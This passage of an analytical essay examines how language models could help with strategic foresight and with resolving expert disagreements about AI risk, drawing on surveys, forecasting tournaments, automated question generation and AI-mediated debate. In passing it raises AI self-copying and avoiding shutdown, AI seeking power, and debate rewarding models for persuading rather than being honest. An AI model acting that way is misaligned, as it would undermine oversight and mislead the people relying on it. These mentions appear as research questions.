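However, 39% of users named saving time as the main benefit, and only 10% named better scenario development. Even the time savings seem limited for most users. The World Economic Forum says that most rely on AI for simple research tasks, and that this use makes a workflow about 10–15% faster.

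The most common worry, which 30% raised, was that AI's output is unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. The World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025), an article about the survey, sums up the complaint about originality as "more remix than revelation". Another 12% mentioned the difficulty of checking AI's sources and reasoning, and 10% mentioned its dependence on English-language, Western and historical material. These figures count only people who chose to mention each concern, so more might have agreed if asked directly.

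Of the respondents who had used AI for foresight, 43% called it essential or highly useful, compared with 16% of those who hadn't. The World Economic Forum attributes the difference to experience, but people who expect little from a tool are also less likely to try it. The respondents came from the networks of the two organisations and the Dubai Future Foundation, and the survey didn't test whether AI improved anyone's scenarios.

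### Fluent stories and cheap alternatives

Critics worry that fluent scenarios will persuade people more than the evidence justifies. Adding details to a story often makes it more convincing but cannot make it more likely. "The treaty collapses in 2031" is at least as probable as "the treaty collapses in 2031 after a whistleblower reveals a data centre under a Chinese steelworks", although the longer version is easier to imagine. Language models can add as many such details as a user asks for, and may draw them from fiction such as spy novels.

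*Generative artificial intelligence for managerial foresight* (Cristofaro, Augier and Leoni, 2026) cites another researcher's term for this, "hallucinated foresight", meaning plausible stories that reflect biases in the training data instead of real signs of change. In the paper's own experiment, 252 professionals evaluated product ideas from Kickstarter with no, moderate or heavy use of AI. Moderate use strengthened the link between thinking about the future and innovative behaviour, while both heavy use and no use weakened it. Participants' comments suggested that heavy users left too much of the thinking to the AI and fixated on its suggestions. The experiment measured innovation rather than the accuracy of forecasts, so it supports the critics only indirectly.

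Supporters can reply that a planner who pays for one expensive scenario is even more likely to become attached to it. When scenarios cost almost nothing, a planner can ask for forty, including the strongest story in which the favoured policy fails, and test them against one another. If two stories start from the same facts and end differently, the planner can research the step where they diverge. Any claim with a date and a clear test can also become a forecast. Forethought also suggests checking the method on historical situations and against expert judgement, but concedes that no such check can fully show whether a scenario captures real forces or is just a coherent story.

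I think the reply succeeds when the aim is to find ways a plan could fail, because a planner can investigate each suggested failure separately, wherever the idea came from. It doesn't work for estimating probabilities. Suppose a simulated treaty collapses in 60 of 200 runs. The 95% interval for the collapse rate is about 24% to 36%, and 20,000 runs would narrow it to less than a percentage point either side. But this is the collapse rate in the simulation. If the simulated governments never concede and real ones sometimes do, more runs will narrow the interval without correcting that error.

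## Whether disputed strategic questions can be settled in time

Forecasts, literature reviews and scenarios are most useful to a strategist when they settle a dispute that is holding up a decision. The two advisers discussed earlier, for example, disagree about whether a funder should pay for work on treaty verification. Their crux is whether inspectors would find a hidden data centre within months. Resolving it takes five steps.

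| Step | On the detection crux | What language models speed up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the crux | Notice that the dispute depends on detection and not on whether governments would sign | Comparing the advisers' written arguments |
| Word it so that someone can check it | Fix the size of the data centre, the inspectors' powers and the deadline | Drafting and criticising many versions |
| Gather evidence or forecasts | Read the record of past inspections, ask forecasters, run an exercise | Reading and forecasting, but not the exercise |
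| Agree on what each result would mean | Each adviser writes down how far each result would move them | Pointing out inconsistent answers |
| Update | The advisers change their recommendations, or explain why not | Very little |

The fourth step is easy to skip. But unless the advisers say in advance what it would mean if inspectors had taken two years to find a similar site, each can interpret that result to fit their existing view.

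### What an answer is worth before a deadline

Suppose the funder has two options. Option A, the verification work, produces 100 units of benefit if inspectors would find hidden data centres quickly and nothing if they wouldn't. Option B, a safety programme, produces 50 units either way. The funder thinks there is a 40% chance that inspectors would find them quickly, so A produces 40 units on average and the funder should choose B.

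With a perfect answer, the funder would choose A in the 40% of cases where it works and B in the rest. The average benefit would be 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70, which is 20 more than without the answer.

Real research is less reliable. Suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is right.

| Study's answer | Chance of getting it | Chance that inspectors would succeed | Best option | Average benefit |
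| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They would succeed | 44% | 73% | A | 73 |
| They would fail | 56% | 14% | B | 50 |

The overall average is 60, so the study is worth 10. If the study were right only 60% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because a favourable answer would raise the chance of success to exactly 50%. A would then be only as good as B, and the funder would have no reason to switch.

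The funder may also miss the decision deadline while waiting for the study. If missing it means getting no benefit, and the chance of missing it is *m*, waiting is worth (1 − *m*) × 60 on average. This is more than the 50 from choosing B now only if *m* is below 16.7%. Even a perfect answer isn't worth waiting for if *m* is above 28.6%. The funder could accept a much higher chance of missing the deadline if it could commit to B now and switch to A later, so it is worth asking whether that is possible before paying for faster research.

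### The limit on speed

Suppose the study would normally take six months, and language models make 60% of the work 20 times faster. The study then takes

0.4 × 6 + (0.6 × 6) ÷ 20 = 2.4 + 0.18 ≈ 2.6 months.

If models did 60% of the work on a six-month project instantly, the project would still take 2.4 months, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Extending the models' help to 80% of the work, without making them faster, would reduce the total to about 1.4 months. Past a certain point, a strategist therefore saves more time by finding help with the slow steps, such as interviews and checking, than by using a faster model.

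A funder who decides in four months would get the faster study in time but not the slower one.

### An attempt to settle a dispute about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has made the most thorough attempts to find and resolve cruxes about AI with human participants. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

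Some readers suspected that the participants had not spent enough time on AI or had not understood each other. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that 22 people took part for eight weeks. The "concerned" half were AI safety researchers and other experts, and the "sceptical" half were nine superforecasters and two experts. Both groups forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

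| Group | People | Median hours | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned | 11 | 31 | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 11 | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Most of the gap remained, and the arguments don't explain all of the small change in forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

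Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and four into questions for forecasts of about an hour.

For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The institute then calculated how likely a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen. In one of its illustrations, a concerned person forecasts a 25% chance of catastrophe and thinks there is a 20% chance of an event that would lower that forecast to 6.2%. For the weighted average to stay at 25%, the forecast must rise to 29.7% if the event doesn't happen. The more likely result therefore changes the forecast by less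 than five percentage points, compared with almost 19 if the event happens.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average reduce the gap between their forecasts by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Part of the reason is mathematical. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will raise their forecast to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast accounts for the whole 0.1%. So a sceptic can expect only small updates on average, whichever questions the organisers choose.

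### Cost and worldview

Some of the project's obstacles were practical. Its funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended a grant of $150,000, and participants spent roughly 1,200 hours in total, judging by the median. The institute collected forecasts on only about one in eight of the ideas, and it didn't ask how people would update if several surprising things happened together. The discussions ended in May 2023, but *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the post announcing the results, did not appear until March 2024. Language models could help with all of these problems, especially the nine months of analysis and writing.

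Differences in worldview were another obstacle. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others to extinction. Each group could already summarise the other's arguments well, so a model that explained them more clearly would probably have helped little.

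The two groups also tended to have different cruxes. The concerned group's most informative questions were about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. The sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Research that answered one group's questions would often not change the other's views. Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, which a literature search cannot answer in advance.

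Differences in worldview seem to have kept the disagreement open more than the cost of searching for cruxes did. A cheaper search might find a better crux among the ideas the institute had to leave out, but even a crux twice as good would close only about a tenth of the gap. The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed strongly, so advisers who start closer together may close more of theirs.

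The advisers may not need to agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, compared with the concerned group's 40%. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing most people called for the same policies as a 25% chance. If a funder would back the same programme at either probability, the decision doesn't depend on which is right, and the advisers can save months by checking this first.

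Scientists who try adversarial collaboration also seldom report a simple change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed participants in such collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers, such as having learned when each side's theory applies. Learning when each theory applies can be enough for a strategist. If advisers learn that inspectors can find large data centres but not small ones, they can recommend a treaty that covers only large ones.

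### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried a more systematic way of finding good questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to draw simplified Bayesian networks, diagrams showing how the probability of one event depends on others. An expert might start with the chance that AI nearly wipes out humanity by 2100, then name an earlier event that would change that chance a lot. They would then assume this event had happened and name the next one.

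The scenario trees described earlier divide up possible futures, whereas a conditional tree contains the events an expert would learn the most from. Even a dramatic event doesn't belong in the tree if it leaves the final probability unchanged.

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) reports that the study involved 21 AI experts and a group of highly skilled general forecasters. It also invites the public to forecast the four most informative indicators and how each would affect the final question. The research ran from May 2022 to October 2023, and the institute published it in August 2024. AI changed a great deal in those 27 months. With a faster process, researchers could have redrawn the trees after each major model release.

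### Writing questions automatically

FutureSearch has automated much of the work of writing and resolving forecasting questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, describe a system that works in several steps:

1. It starts with 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles.
2. An agent researches each one on the web and proposes up to seven rough questions.
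3. Another agent adds precise rules for deciding the answer.
4. Further agents check that each question is clear, that better research would improve the forecast, and that an agent will be able to find the answer.
5. A program removes duplicates.

Over about six days in autumn 2025, the system wrote 14,073 questions and kept 1,499. In January 2026, three agents running Gemini 3 Pro resolved them, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a fourth opinion when they disagreed.

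A human expert checked 100 of the answers. Two were wrong, and two were for questions that the system should have cancelled. Each check took 13 minutes on average, so resolving all 1,499 questions by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the questions needed cancelling (95% interval: 1.1% to 8.4%). They describe this as better than Metaculus's historical rate of about 8%, but the interval includes 8%, so the two rates could be the same. Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions and accepted 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

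The agents had the most trouble confirming that something obscure had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations linked to Venezuela to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got the answer wrong because they searched Google when they needed to search the list itself. Strategists would face the same problem when asking whether a laboratory had quietly changed a safety procedure.

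The system checks questions for clarity and difficulty, but not for whether an answer would change anyone's mind. Bosse and colleagues list relevance to decisions as only a secondary goal. All the questions resolved within about three months, and they leave conditional questions, such as what would follow if a policy passed, to future work. The system could therefore do most of the wording once the two advisers have found their crux, but it can't yet pick it out from a large set of clear questions.

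*Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) describes a related system that starts from research papers instead of news. It filters the questions partly by how important and neglected they are, which is closer to what a strategist needs.

### Turning arguments into models

Another approach is to find cruxes by mapping the arguments. The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) did this by hand. Its researchers read widely, consulted experts and diagrammed the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk, using software that could accept probability estimates.

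*Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) presents AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to extract such diagrams from written arguments. If two advisers each wrote a memo, the system could turn both into the same kind of model, and a program could look for the difference that matters most. In the following invented example, both advisers think the treaty would fail if three things happened.

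| Step | First adviser | Second adviser | First adviser's total after adopting the second's number for this step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A government builds a hidden data centre | 50% | 40% | 29% |
| Inspectors miss it for years | 80% | 20% | 9% |
| The treaty then fails | 90% | 80% | 32% |
| All three happen | 36% | 6% | – |

Changing only the second number removes most of the gap, so the disagreement is mostly about detection. A program can repeat this calculation for a fifty-step model in less than a second.

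The extraction is harder to trust than the arithmetic. As a check, two other people independently extracted models by hand from two papers on AI risk. Meyer writes in the thesis's *Preface* that the extractions converged on structure but varied in their probabilities. That matters for the example, where the structures are identical and only the probabilities are in dispute. An author who writes that detection would be "difficult" may mean 20% or 60%, so any number a language model extracts from that word is a guess. The simplest remedy is to use the system for the structure and ask the advisers for their own numbers.

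Meyer argues in the thesis's *Discussion* chapter that extraction errors can be useful because they often reveal ambiguities that human readers miss. That is plausible for an author who can clarify the text, but a funder comparing forty published papers can't ask every author what they meant.

The comparison also works only if both people divide the problem into the same steps. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that people who disagree often see the world in different terms, a difference that lists of conditional questions can miss. It suggests borrowing the other person's structure and filling in one's own probabilities. A language model could prepare both versions for each adviser. If an adviser gets 36% with their own structure and 10% with their colleague's, the two need to discuss the structure.

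### Models as mediators

The closest test of a model helping opponents settle a dispute comes from psychology. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture. Two groups of researchers disagreed about whether the overestimate is larger when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where the viewer lives. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes using language models to organise the two sides' claims, identify the central disagreements and draft experiments. The researchers refined the designs and ran two experiments, which showed that the overestimate was larger in that case. The two sides' confidence in the main hypotheses then moved closer together.

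This covers all five steps of resolving a crux. However, the researchers didn't compare the process with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so it's unknown how much the AI contributed. They could also run an experiment that bore directly on the dispute, but nobody can run such an experiment on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

Other experiments test whether AI can make one person's judgements more accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people with mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They were more accurate after hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides than after talking to one. But an earlier version of the paper, *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), explains that the single adviser argued for the right answer only half the time, so being better than that adviser is a low standard for debate to meet.

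*Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people's inaccurate predictions*, a preprint, tests a model as an opponent in conversation. According to the preprint, people often avoid such exchanges with each other because they are unpleasant or inconvenient. An adviser could at least practise against a model before meeting a colleague. But a model can also persuade people of something false. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, warn that debate rewards models for convincing the judge, which isn't always the same as being honest, and propose having models work together to resolve their disagreements instead.

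None of these experiments had experts settle a strategic question about AI.

### Which cruxes a model can settle

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, divides the premises in debates about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Dividing disputed strategic questions in a similar way shows where faster research helps.

| Crux | What would settle it | What models can do |
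| --- | --- | --- |
| How long did inspectors take to find past secret weapons sites? | Historical records | Produce a sourced table, which a person can check within days |
| Does a draft treaty let inspectors enter private data centres? | The text and legal opinion | Find the relevant clauses and similar treaties within days |
| Could inspectors find a hidden data centre within six months? | An exercise in which one team hides equipment and another looks for it | Help to design the exercise and forecast the result |
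| Will evaluators find by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown? | Tests of future models | Forecast the result |
| Would a pause on AI training reduce the risk of disaster? | No single event | Make causal forecasts, which remain largely untested |
| How much should a funder care about people in 2100 compared with people today? | A judgement about values | Set out the positions and what each implies |
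| What counts as humans losing control of AI? | A choice of definition | Find cases in which the definitions give different answers |

The first two questions need only existing documents, and models may well save enough time on them to affect a decision. The next two need something to happen in the world, and better models don't remove the need to wait for it. A forecast can stand in for the result, but it is only as reliable as the forecaster's record on such questions, and forecasts of AI progress have tended to underestimate it.

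Disagreements about definitions can be the quickest to settle. If one of a funder's two advisers uses "pause" to mean a ban on all training and the other uses it to mean a limit on the largest models, a language model comparing their memos might detect the difference within minutes. Disagreements about values may never go away, but the advisers can show the funder which option follows from each set of values. If both lead to the same option, the funder doesn't have to wait to decide.

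Advisers can sometimes replace a slow crux with one they can settle sooner. They can't run an inspection exercise in a week, but the sceptical adviser might agree to withdraw the objection if inspectors usually found past weapons sites within a year. The historical question is weaker evidence about data centres, so its answer might be right 75% of the time, compared with 90% for the exercise. In the funder's example, the weaker answer is worth 7.5 units and the stronger one 15. The weaker answer is still the better choice if the exercise would finish after the deadline.

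*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes a way to score judgements that nobody can check in time. The method rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' judgements, including how informative a question would be. This gives them feedback within days instead of decades. But the method measures agreement, so a mistake that everyone shares would go unnoticed.

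### Building tools now or waiting for better models

Lukas Finnveden, writing for Forethought in 2024, supports early work on AI tools for understanding the world but also gives the main reasons for waiting. One is the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods using more computing power eventually beat those relying on human knowledge. A carefully built scaffold may therefore be useless after the next model release. Another is that AI companies have strong reasons to improve their agents and far more money to do it with.

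Automated question writing illustrates the tradeoff in waiting for better models. Finnveden recommended working on it, but worried that the models of 2024 might not be good enough and that the work could be much easier with the next generation. FutureSearch generated its 1,499 questions about 13 months later. A team that waited a year would have had an easier task, but would have started with no experience of what goes wrong.

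Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that people should leave some work until AI can do it cheaply. They argue for acting early because companies may take months or years to build a tool that few customers want to pay for, even after models are good enough. A tool that lasts only until the next model may still be worth building if important decisions must be made before then. By this reasoning, a tool that takes four months to build and becomes obsolete after twelve has to justify the effort of building it through the decisions made in the eight months between.

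Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* expects AI to do more of the development work, so that anyone with enough computing power could build strong tools quickly. It argues against waiting until the tools are trivial to build, because the order in which new abilities arrive may matter a lot. It also says that some preparation takes time however good the models are. For example, an organisation that wants to automate its research later could start recording its researchers' discussions now.

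Researchers can test a future model on old questions if they keep later information out of its training, but they can't make people forget what has happened. To learn which kinds of AI advice help people forecast 2027, they have to run the experiment before 2027 is over.

The case for starting now is strongest for work that takes calendar time, such as keeping records, testing people and building a history of forecasts, and weakest for prompts and scaffolds that a better model would replace. A small organisation can act on both points by using ordinary commercial models and spending its own effort on the records.

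### Earning trust

Trust affects the value of research. Suppose a forecasting tool is right 80% of the time, but a funder believes it is right only 60% of the time. The funder will rationally ignore it, and an answer that could have been worth 10 units is worth nothing. If the funder believes the tool is right 80% of the time but it is actually right 50% of the time, following it reduces the average benefit from 50 units to 45.

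A tool that is right 80% of the time would usually need a track record of about 35 resolved questions to show that it does better than 60%. The questions should include plenty of events that happened as well as events that didn't, since a tool that always answered No would have been right on 71% of FutureSearch's questions. Automated question writing could supply near-term questions on a particular subject for such a test, and Bosse and colleagues suggest AI development and geopolitics for future question sets.

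Forethought expects this problem to be mildest in forecasting, where outcomes eventually show who was right, and worst in conceptual research, where people are bad at telling whether an argument has clarified a question or only feels satisfying.

Forethought also worries about "trust lock-in", in which people rely on an early, mediocre tool and stay with it because it recommends itself. Forethought isn't sure that holding back good tools would help, since some other tool would become established first. It mainly proposes letting outsiders inspect how tools work and measure how they behave.

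Both sides in a dispute have to trust the tool. Finnveden suggests that people are more willing to invest in a new method before they know whether it will support their side. If they see the results first, they may find reasons to set them aside, as Scott Alexander did with the treaty forecasts. The two advisers could choose a tool together, test it on 35 old questions about inspections, and write down how much each possible answer would change their views before asking it about the hidden data centre.
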